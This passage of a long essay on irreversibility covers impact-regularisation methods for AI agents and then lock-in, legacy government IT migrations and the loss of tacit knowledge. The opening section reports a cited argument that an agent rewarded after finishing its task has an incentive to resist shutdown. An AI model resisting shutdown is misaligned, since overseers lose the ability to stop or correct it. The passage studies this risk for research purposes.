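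Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the start of the task. They also replaced the penalty with a reward for remaining able to do other things afterwards. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state, and the agent earns

future-task reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × V_i

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and β weights future tasks relative to the current one. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before then. V_i is the value of being able to do task i.

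If V_i depended only on the agent's own distance from the goal, the agent would take the sushi again, because tasks that involve sushi require uneaten sushi. So the researchers added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start:

V_i = E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(b))]

N_i(s) is the number of steps the real agent needs to complete task i from its current state, and N_i(b) is the number the reference agent needs. The larger number determines the value. If γ is 0.9, the real agent needs two steps and the reference agent needs five, the value is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The real agent gains nothing from being able to finish sooner than the reference agent. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can't do any task that needs it, so the real agent has no reason to take it. But the reference agent still has an intact vase at home, so the real agent loses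 reward by leaving the door open.

In the experiments, an exact version of this method avoided both side effects and interference on four maps but ran out of memory on the fifth. On that map, a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

Comparing with the starting state also brings back offsetting, since the agent may again return the rescued vase to the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every moment that the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other damage. The paper adds that many tasks have no clear finishing point, and that an agent that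 keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. It concludes that offsetting remained unsolved.

Vika also suggests a compromise: restarting the comparison whenever the agent earns a reward. This only works if rewards are rare, because rewards at every step would make it the same as the stepwise baseline.

Doing nothing may be a poor standard for comparison, whichever starting point the check uses. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee over the seats counts as no damage by comparison. The longer the agent has been running, the harder it also is to imagine what would have happened without it.

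The stepwise comparison remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it avoids penalizing an agent repeatedly for one action and doesn't penalize inaction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty to language-model agents, comparing each proposed action with a cautious alternative in the current state. Their method becomes stricter after bad outcomes and guarantees a limit on the long-run average rate of such outcomes, but this doesn't help much if the ones that do occur are permanent.

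## Increasing returns and network effects

One firm took all five steps of the billing project, so its manager could at least have kept a running total. When thousands of people each take a single step, nobody can do that, and a market can settle on a product or standard that its users cannot practically abandon.

Reversible steps are most likely to become irreversible when there are increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each new user as more people adopt it. Its makers may learn to improve it, or its users may benefit from using the same thing as everyone else, which economists call a network effect. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, even if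 no driver had a preference at first.

### Arthur's model

Arthur's model has two competing technologies, A and B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each adopter picks whichever technology offers more on the day and keeps it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, illustrates the model with numbers equivalent to these, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology:

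| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1 n_A | 8 + 0.1 n_B |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1 n_A | 10 + 0.1 n_B |

The first few adopters follow their own tastes. But a type S adopter will choose A if

8 + 0.1 n_A > 10 + 0.1 n_B

or, rearranging,

n_A − n_B > 2 / 0.1 = 20

The barrier is the difference in taste divided by the value each earlier adopter adds. Once A leads by 21 adopters, both types choose A, so every newcomer increases the lead and nobody adopts B again. If B leads by 21 instead, everyone adopts B from then on.

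Until then, the lead rises by one when a type R adopter arrives and falls by one when a type S adopter arrives, like a running count of heads minus tails. (This assumes that anyone facing a tie follows their own taste.) Let T(d) be the expected number of further adopters before lock-in when the lead is d. The next arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down, so

T(d) = 1 + ½ T(d + 1) + ½ T(d − 1)

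T is zero at leads of 21 and −21, which gives T(d) = 21² − d². A market that starts level therefore takes an average of 441 adopters to lock in. About half of such markets would lock in within 330 adopters, but a few take much longer and raise the average. If each earlier adopter were worth only 0.05, lock-in would require a lead of 41 and take an average of 1,681 adopters.

If early luck gives A a lead of only ten, its chance of winning is (21 + 10)/42, or 74%. Arthur showed that with constant or diminishing returns, such luck averages out and each technology ends up with half the market.

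Each adopter could have chosen differently, but none of them chose the overall outcome. The person who extends a technology's lead from 20 adopters to 21 does the same thing as the person who extended it from 0 to 1. Examined separately, each adoption is a sensible choice of the better option.

Just after lock-in, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would bring type S adopters back to B. After another hundred adopters, the lead is 121 and the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1. This is why Arthur argued that small taxes and subsidies stop working once a market has locked in.

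### Switching costs, network effects and expectations

A private switching cost is the burden one user would bear by switching to an alternative, whatever anyone else does. It includes buying new equipment, losing data and taking the time to learn a new routine. A household may stay with a bank it dislikes because of this cost.

Network effects can keep people using a technology even when switching is free. If everyone in Arthur's model could switch technologies at any time for free, the remaining users of B would also do better with A once A was 21 ahead, and their switching would make A's lead grow faster. Puffert describes a similar problem among farmers who might replace pesticides with predatory insects. Pesticide drifting from neighbours' fields often kills the insects, so one farmer can't usefully switch alone.

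Expectations can determine which technology wins before its network is large. Puffert reports that in the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats, manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it and concluded that it would win. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in more likely, so careful forecasting does not protect against lock-in when individuals are forecasting one another's choices.

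The way to reverse course depends on the cause. A grant can pay for one user's retraining, but overcoming a network effect requires enough people to switch together, and a believable announcement may change expectations. Many real cases involve a mixture of causes. When a railway's wheels or track wear out, the replacements have to fit the equipment still in use, so a gauge can outlast every piece of equipment built for it. A railway that changed its gauge alone would also lose its connections with neighbouring railways.

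### A trap that users would pay to escape

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied a case where private switching costs are low. A student can deactivate a TikTok or Instagram account and return later to find its content and contacts unchanged. They recruited more than 1,000 American college students online and asked them to choose repeatedly between keeping their accounts and receiving various sums of money. To encourage honest answers, they said they would hold some randomly selected students to their choices.

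Active users valued leaving for four weeks under different conditions:

| Question | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if the researchers also ask other participating students to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for all participating students at their university to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
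| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the $79 difference as a measure of the harm of being left out while others stay. Students who did not use TikTok would also have paid, an average of $65, for the others to quit.

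One student can therefore leave the app easily, but many students want a campus where nobody uses it. A student who leaves alone doesn't bring that about and is left out while the others keep using the app.

Even an agreement to leave together might not last. Users still wanted $39 or $37 to leave if the researchers were asking the others to leave too, partly because some of the others might refuse and because the app would still connect students to the rest of the world. Bursztyn and colleagues also suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few on campus with access. They doubt that coordination alone would end the trap, since each student might be tempted to return. Drivers who agree to change sides of the road would not be tempted to change back.

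The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median Instagram user wanted $10 to accept everyone leaving, although the average user would have paid $6. Answers about a world without the platform suggest the opposite, perhaps because that question was hypothetical and covered the whole world. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. The researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university, so they never ran a campus-wide deactivation. When they repeated the exercise with map apps, students wanted to be paid to give those up together, so the method doesn't make every product look unwanted.

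In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) explain how such a trap could form. The first users join because they like the platform. Each new user makes staying out a little worse, until even people who wish the platform didn't exist are better off joining. The experiment took place after both platforms had become popular, so the researchers could not observe this process. But fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist. About 76% of these users on Instagram mentioned it, compared with 40% on TikTok. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction.

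### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the layout to the inventor Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and new designs were already making jamming avoidable.

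Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. Because rival manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply and retraining typists was expensive, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well between 1895 and 1905. Any one of them could easily have changed back, but their switch gave new typists even less reason to learn another layout.

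David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. His evidence included the US Navy's wartime experiments with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The experiments apparently showed that typists' extra speed would repay the cost of retraining them within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Their *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) criticizes the Navy study in detail. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved by 75%, while eighteen who received more training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who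 owned the patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the US government's purchasing agency tried Dvorak's layout again in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

This criticism seriously weakens the claim that switching would pay for itself in days, but not most of David's historical account. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how typing lessons spread QWERTY. They cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. Even if Norman is right, a modest gain in speed may not justify the trouble of relearning for an experienced typist.

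### When is lock-in inefficient?

Lock-in is inefficient only if leaving would be worth more to everyone together than it would cost them.

Suppose a thousand firms use an old standard, and switching to a better one would cost each of them £200. If each would gain £150 when they all switched, they are right to stay, because the gain is less than the cost. If each would gain £300 instead, switching together would produce a net benefit of £100,000, but a firm that switched alone would spend £200 and gain nothing.

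Liebowitz and Margolis would also count the cost of bringing the firms together. If the meetings, contracts and enforcement would cost £120,000, the firms should still stay. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they call an error a market failure only if it was remediable, meaning that people knew or could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it. They think such errors are rare because anyone who spots one can profit by fixing it.

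In another version of Arthur's model, everyone has the same tastes, but they can still end up with the worse technology. The payoff from adopting A is 10 + 0.1n and from adopting B is 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of people who have already adopted that technology. The first adopter picks A, and so does everyone after that, because A's payoff rises with each adoption while B's stays at 4. Yet B would have the higher payoff if each technology had the same number of earlier adopters and that number were above 30. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen B.

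An owner of B who foresaw this could subsidise the early adopters and raise the price later. On these numbers, winning the first twenty adopters would take about 63 in subsidies, while the first hundred adopters would gain 390 more from B than from A. If the owner waited until 90 people had adopted A, the subsidies would come to about 380. The remedy therefore depends on B having an owner who knows how good it will become and acts early, and some conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, had no owner.

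Some experimental evidence supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no laboratory market that stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). The British railways are a harder case for them. Until the mid-twentieth century, they carried coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Research by Scott, cited by Puffert, found that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and regulations required it to carry them or compensate their owners. The old wagons disappeared only after the government had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

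This counts as a remediable error only if changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble, which Scott did not examine. David later acknowledged that judging the economic importance of path dependence involves difficult questions about what would otherwise have happened. Someone planning how to reverse course doesn't need to know whether the lock-in is efficient, because reversal is just as hard either way.

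### Moving together and building gateways

Users sometimes escape lock-in. North America had six widely used railway gauges by the 1870s, but settled on one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made the differences expensive. Railways had merged into larger systems or were cooperating, so a few organisations could arrange the change. Spain, however, still has its own gauge, partly because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

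An early lead can also be too small to matter. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for home video recorders for nearly two years, yet VHS was outselling it within months of launching there in 1977. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this mainly to playing time, since the new VHS machines could record for four hours and Betamax for two. Most households had not yet bought a recorder, so VHS could win without persuading many people to switch.

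Gateway technologies, such as adapters and file converters, offer another way out by letting users of one system benefit from the users of another. They are easy to add to Arthur's first model. Let g be the share of the network benefit that crosses between A and B, so that A's network is worth 0.1(n_A + g n_B) and B's is worth 0.1(n_B + g n_A). A type S adopter now chooses A only if

n_A − n_B > 2 / (0.1 × (1 − g))

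With no gateway, the barrier is 20. It rises to 40 if half the benefit crosses the gateway, and to 200 if 90% does. With full interoperability there is no barrier, and people can follow their tastes. A good gateway can also reopen a locked-in market. At a lead of 121, a 90% gateway reduces A's network advantage to 1.21, which is less than the 2 points by which type S adopters prefer B, so they start choosing B again.

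Compatibility with old equipment helps for a similar reason. Many computer users moved from DOS to Windows, which ran on the machines they already had, whereas moving to a Macintosh meant replacing much of their hardware.

But a gateway removes only the obstacle it was built to remove. In the 1980s, Apple's IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak's layout. David doubted that many people would use it. Typists no longer had to find a compatible machine, but they still had to relearn where the letters were.

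Social pressure to choose a product can also persist when that product works with its rivals. Bursztyn and colleagues note that iPhones can exchange messages with Android phones but show them in green bubbles instead of blue ones. The colour marks out the person without an iPhone, and some people may buy one to avoid the stigma.

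## Accumulated dependencies: old software in government and finance

Even a single organisation can create lock-in by connecting its own programs to one another, as the billing firm did. Some government agencies have been adding such connections for sixty years.

### How a replaceable program becomes hard to replace

Suppose a pensions office installs a program in 1975 to calculate what it owes each pensioner. In the first month, the office could spend a few weeks going back to paper, or buy a different program and switch to it in about the same time.

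Then other programs start to use the file of payments that the original program produces every night. One prints letters, another prepares tax forms, and a third sends totals to the finance ministry. Each takes a few days to write and could be switched off in an hour.

The programmers also come to rely on things that nobody promised them. The payments file happens to list the oldest pensioners first, so the letters program finds everyone over 100 by reading from the top and stopping at the first younger person. Software engineers call this problem Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright: once a program has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, documented or not. A new payments program that listed pensioners in a different order could follow the documentation exactly and still break the letters program.

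Some rules end up recorded only in the code. In 1988 the office settles a dispute by agreeing to pay one group of widows a week early, and a programmer adds a line to do this. Twenty years later the agreement has gone missing. Anyone reading the code can see that the office pays these widows early, but can't tell whether it has to.

Even faults can become hard to remove. Suppose the original program overstates every payment by a penny, and the programmer who handles the tax forms subtracts a penny instead of waiting for a repair. Anyone who later corrects the original error will make the amount on every tax form a penny too low.

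Meanwhile, the people who remember all this retire. Their successors don't know which oddities matter, so they must either copy them all into a replacement or investigate each one.

### A small dependency graph

A dependency graph has a point for each program and a link wherever one program uses another's output. The table describes a graph with six programs.

| Program | Year added | Uses output from |
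|---|---|---|
| A. Accounts | 1975 | None |
| B. Letters | 1979 | A |
| C. Tax forms | 1984 | A |
| D. Archive | 1992 | B and C |
| E. Fraud checks | 2003 | A and C |
| F. Website | 2012 | D and E |

Suppose six programs, A to F, share data. B, C and E read from A, and D and F depend on their output. Adding a seventh program that reads from A means writing one new link and changing none of the other six. Removing F is just as easy, because nothing depends on it. But removing A means finding a new source of data for B, C and E. If their output changes as a result, D and F may need changes too, and somebody has to test all five either way.

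This pattern is common because of the order in which organisations build things. Suppose that each new program reads from exactly one existing program, chosen at random. When there are n programs, the average number downstream of the k-th oldest is

n/k − 1

With 200 programs, 199 others depend on the oldest, directly or indirectly. On average, 19 depend on the tenth and one depends on the hundredth. Real programs often read from several others, which makes the numbers larger. The program an organisation most wants to replace because of its age is therefore also likely to have the most programs depending on it. Similarly, later changes to a protein can make an early change harmful to reverse.

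### Systems that governments have not managed to replace

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, scored 69 old federal systems on attributes such as age, programming language and security risk. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) lists the 11 most in need of modernisation. These 11 were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight used outdated languages and seven had known security weaknesses. Two had no modernisation plan, and only three had a plan that fully covered the milestones, the work and what would happen to the old system.

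GAO had published a similar list of ten systems in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of them, and four of the ten appeared again on the new list. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, typically about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems.

Modernisation can also take a long time to save money. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) examined a federal fund that had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Twenty-four of the projects are expected to save a combined $1.06 billion, but only 11 had saved anything so far, for a total of $13.5 million.

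The Individual Master File shows how long a replacement can take. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has kept individual taxpayers' accounts in this system since the 1960s. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), virtually all the agency's applications and processes depend on the system's output, directly or indirectly. The IRS began its current modernisation effort in 2009 and had spent $2 billion on it by September 2024. One major milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023.

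Besides technical difficulty, the IRS's own decisions delayed the replacement. GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* describes how the IRS at one point suspended two projects essential to the replacement and reassigned their staff because it had higher priorities. In March 2025 it paused its modernisation programmes again to reconsider its strategy. But the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that a new engine for processing individual accounts has handled some critical runs since mid-2025.

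Britain has similar problems but less complete records. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that 28% of central government systems were "legacy" in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. Legacy systems include those that their suppliers no longer support or that nobody can update. These estimates are rough, and about 15% of the organisations surveyed could not give one. In *Understanding our digital systems*, the Government Digital Service says it had planned to gather fuller data by June 2026 but postponed this to the autumn. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* reports a think tank's count that put nearly a quarter of 319 assessed systems in the highest risk category.

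The British review also explains why departments keep putting the work off. Maintaining an old system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern one, so replacing it looks attractive over a decade. But half of the survey's respondents said money meant for old systems frequently goes to something else. The driver licensing agency, for instance, had to spend such money on new rules for electric vehicles. A department can easily reverse each postponement the following year, but by then there are more old systems, and they are harder and more expensive to repair.

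### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but continued to use Lloyds's computer systems. It could keep using them until 2024, have another company run a copy of them, or move to a different platform. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017.

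The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the fullest official account of what followed, explains why the banking supervisor fined TSB. TSB's managers planned backwards from the target date instead of first working out how long the job would take. When the programme ran late, they publicly announced a new target date almost a month before the board approved a new plan. The work soon fell behind again, and they departed from the testing plan to keep to the new date.

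In one especially important departure from the plan, TSB accepted its supplier's proposal to test only one of the platform's two data centres, although it had intended to test them running together. The centres were supposed to share the work so that key services would survive if one failed. Staff agreed to the change informally, kept no record and did not tell the board, because they thought it was purely technical. The regulator criticised TSB for never properly assessing how its departures from the plan affected the overall risk.

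On 10 April 2018 TSB's board approved a formal notice to Lloyds that committed the bank to leaving the Lloyds platform. The final report on the new platform's performance tests arrived a week later. TSB moved its data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, after which it was largely impossible to go back.

Every customer's balance transferred to the penny, as TSB (2019) pointed out, but many customers could not reach their accounts. The two data centres had inconsistent settings, and online and mobile banking sessions failed. Customers turned to the branches and telephone lines, which could not handle so many enquiries. The disruption affected all 550 branches, and some problems lasted for months. TSB had to repair the new platform while millions of people tried to use it. The episode cost the bank £366 million, according to Tech Monitor. Fines listed by the Bank of England total a further £48.65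 million.

Slaughter and May, a law firm that TSB hired to investigate, blamed the failure on the decision to move the customer records all at once. It also concluded that the platform was not ready and the supplier was not fit to run it, as ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* reports. TSB's board disagreed with parts of the review, replying that the bank had moved its cash machines, card payments, mortgages and mobile app in earlier stages and that more than 1,600 employees had taken part in a pilot.

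The regulator, however, concluded that outages or slow recovery in some of those earlier stages should have led TSB to question whether its supplier was ready. Managers instead treated the problems as expected dips in service and assumed the platform would mature before the main move. Everyone involved could have known that the final step was irreversible, but nobody added up the smaller risks that TSB had accepted before it.

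Computer Weekly quotes an account of a more cautious bank migration. IBM and an unnamed financial organisation carried out several trial migrations to a new core banking platform, rolled them back and fixed the faults they found. They opened the finished platform first to project members, then to staff, selected groups of customers, new customers generally and finally existing customers. Because the organisation is unnamed, outsiders can't check how smoothly this went, so the account is much weaker evidence than the findings on TSB. But the method has a clear advantage, because a team that has rolled back several trial migrations has good reason to believe that its rollback procedure works. TSB had also rehearsed, but once its real data had moved, it had almost no way to reverse the migration.

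### Can AI translate the old code away?

Many of these systems use COBOL, a business programming language dating from around 1960, or assembly language, which is close to the processor's instructions. Few young programmers learn either. If AI could translate the old code into a modern language in an afternoon, much of the lock-in might seem to disappear.

In Nextgov's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025), an IRS technology executive said that generative AI could now extract the logic from old code, and that this made "true modernization" possible. The agency aimed to finish most of its modernisation within two years.

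Translation is only part of the job, though. Suppose a bank's COBOL program calculates £1.239 of monthly interest and stores it in a field with two decimal places. COBOL drops the extra digit by default, so the customer gets £1.23. A careless translation might round the amount to £1.24. The difference would average about half a penny per account, or about £25,000 a month across five million accounts.

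A modern AI model can translate the program and keep the £1.23, but the bank still wouldn't know why the program drops the fraction. The customers' contracts may require it, or a programmer in the 1970s may never have thought about it. AI can find the line, search old documents for an explanation and suggest a likely reason. But if nobody wrote the reason down, someone at the bank has to decide what the bank owes its customers.

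The bank also needs to show that the new program does the same thing as the old one. Programmers usually run both on the same data and compare the results. Suppose the IRS did this with a random sample of one million taxpayers' accounts and found no differences. It could then be 95% confident that the true rate of differences was below about three in a million. Across the roughly 163 million taxpayers whose accounts the IRS processes, a rate near that limit could still mean almost 500 errors. The sample would also miss problems that only appear in unusual years or after a change in the law.

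A mathematical proof could cover every possible input, but it requires an exact statement of what "the same thing" means, and Hyrum's law makes that hard to write. If the letters program relies on the order of lines in a file, the proof has to cover that order as well as the payments. AI can help write tests and proofs as well as translations, so this work should also become cheaper. But a new program proven equivalent to the old one would have the same faults.

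The IRS has made progress translating its old code into Java, a modern language. The Treasury Department reports that the agency converted several batches of the processing that comes before updates to taxpayers' accounts and put them into use. The department credits AI tools with improving the performance of the converted code. The agency was still extracting the rules from the old code, which is a separate task, and had not begun work on the runs that finalise accounts. It was also still maintaining the Individual Master File and updating it for new tax laws.

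In Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026), an IRS technology employee said that leaders were pushing AI on staff without the right tools. The complaint may reflect what the agency had bought or approved more than what the best models could do. The IRS had also lost 31% of its IT staff in less than a year. The Treasury Department acknowledges that new recruits are increasingly unfamiliar with the old programming languages, and that many employees who know them are eligible to retire.

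Members of Congress have raised a different concern. Moore and DelBene (2025), writing to the IRS with nine colleagues, cited research suggesting that AI often produces inaccurate code. That research is now weak evidence because models have improved greatly since. They also asked how the IRS would find hidden errors that standard tests miss. This question is harder to dismiss, because a translation that looks correct can still break other software that depends on it.

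AI is therefore removing one important cause of lock-in, the shortage of people who can read and rewrite old code. It can probably also greatly speed up tracing which programs depend on which. But an agency must still get the owners of those programs to agree to changes, settle disputed rules and take responsibility if the new system pays people the wrong amounts.

### Replacing everything at once or piece by piece

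With a full replacement, the organisation doesn't have to keep two systems in step, and it can drop obsolete rules instead of copying them. If the replacement works, the savings also come sooner. But many faults may appear on the same day, just as the old system becomes unavailable.

The alternative is to put a stable interface in front of the old program and gradually replace the program behind it. Programmers call this the strangler fig pattern, after a plant that grows around a tree and can eventually take its place. In the six-program example, the organisation would first build an interface that passes A's data to B, C and E in the form they expect, then redirect those three links once. It could then rebuild one part of A, run the old and new versions side by side, and compare their results before switching to the new one. If a fault appeared later, the organisation could switch the interface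 back to the old version of that part, provided somebody had kept that version up to date.

The IRS intended to keep the option of returning to its old tax system. In Nextgov's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024), the commissioner said the agency wanted a successful period on the new engine and would not turn the old system off right away.

Such caution can be expensive. When the IRS decided to wait until after another tax season to switch to the engine, a watchdog estimated that the delay could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk. If running two systems for another year costs a bank £50 million and a failed switch would cost £366 million, as TSB's did, the extra year pays for itself if it lowers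 the chance of failure by at least 14 percentage points.

Gradual replacement can also cause less obvious problems. Programmers may have to program every change in the law twice, once in each system. Other programs come to depend on the interface between the two systems, which may then become the next program that nobody can remove. If the money runs out halfway, the organisation is left with the old system, part of a new one and the software connecting them, a combination more complicated than what it started with.

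To avoid this, somebody has to plan how to switch off the old system. GAO checked for such plans in the 23 modernisation programmes that the IRS was running in September 2024. Fifteen had an old system to deal with, and the IRS had fully explained what would happen to it in ten of those.

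## Lost skills and unwritten knowledge

An organisation can keep its machines and manuals and still lose the ability to use them. The clerks in the billing project knew which tariffs the old program got wrong, and the organisation lost that knowledge when they left.

Tacit knowledge is what practitioners know how to do but have not fully written down, and perhaps could not. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance, and children learn to ride by wobbling and falling off. Explicit knowledge, such as a recipe or a wiring diagram, is easy to copy and store. Tacit knowledge passes mainly between people who work together, so it can disappear if the last people who have it leave before anyone learns it from them.

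### Why a stopped process looks easy to restart

Suppose a factory stops making a special glass because it has plenty in stock. On the day it stops, it could start again, because the furnace still works, suppliers still sell the ingredients, and the ten people who make the glass are still employed there.

Then people begin to leave. Suppose the work involves five jobs, two people can do each one, and everyone has a 10% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others. After five years, about six of the ten remain on average. But the chance that somebody remains for every job is

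(1 − (1 − 0.9^5)^2)^5 ≈ 0.40

After ten years it is about 6%, although three or four of the original ten are typically still there. Even these figures are optimistic, because the people who stay forget things, suppliers close, and someone eventually wants the space the furnace takes up.

If the factory were still making glass, production would stop the week the last person who could run the furnace left, and the manager would hire or train a replacement. While the factory is idle, the departure disrupts nothing, so nobody notices the lost skill. The manager discovers all such losses at once, when trying to restart production.

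### Could people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

In a 1995 paper reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons might be uninvented to some extent, even though so much of the physics is public. They reasoned that if everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for perhaps two generations, the tacit part of the knowledge might vanish. People could still build the weapons after that, but they would have to partly reinvent them.

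Their first piece of evidence is the original wartime project. By early 1943, physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb quite well, and some thought that putting one together would be easy once they had the nuclear material. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of them were purifying plutonium, which the plan had not included, but many were solving practical problems such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

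MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with a physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Computer models left out important physics, so designers relied on experience to decide which results to trust. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and given up.

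Their third source of evidence is the spread of the bomb to other countries. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. The British team included people who had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory, yet it needed five years. Its explosive parts shrank unevenly as they set, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

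These timings are weaker evidence than they seem. Both countries had to produce their own plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the most important knowledge is hard to pass on. The designers may also have had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge these problems, but note that the laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

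They also worried that countries might lose the knowledge by accident. During a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, American designers lost their main way of discovering mistakes, yet they became more confident in their computer calculations, especially as older colleagues left. When testing resumed, an explosion designed to study the effects of ageing showed that they had severely underestimated those effects.

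Some people would welcome the loss of unwritten knowledge. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost manufacturing knowledge involves Fogbank, a material in some American nuclear warheads. The government has never disclosed what it is. A plant contractor quoted by Lewis (2008) said its composition, use and manufacturing process were all classified, which also limited how many people could remember how to make it.

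In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-carried warhead. The work required a new supply of a material called Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

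The NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules and partly because the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, so the skill of opening one had faded too. Work at the pilot plant lapsed after 2003, when the NNSA moved its funding to other weapons, and only partly resumed the following year. The agency had already dropped the substitute, because it was confident it could make Fogbank again and the Navy preferred a material with a record of successful nuclear tests.

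In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, but still had to postpone the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008.

A 2009 Los Alamos article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, describes the cause. The modern plant cleaned one of the ingredients in a way the old plant had not. The cleaning removed a substance that had left an impurity in the finished Fogbank, and the material needed that impurity to meet its quality standard.

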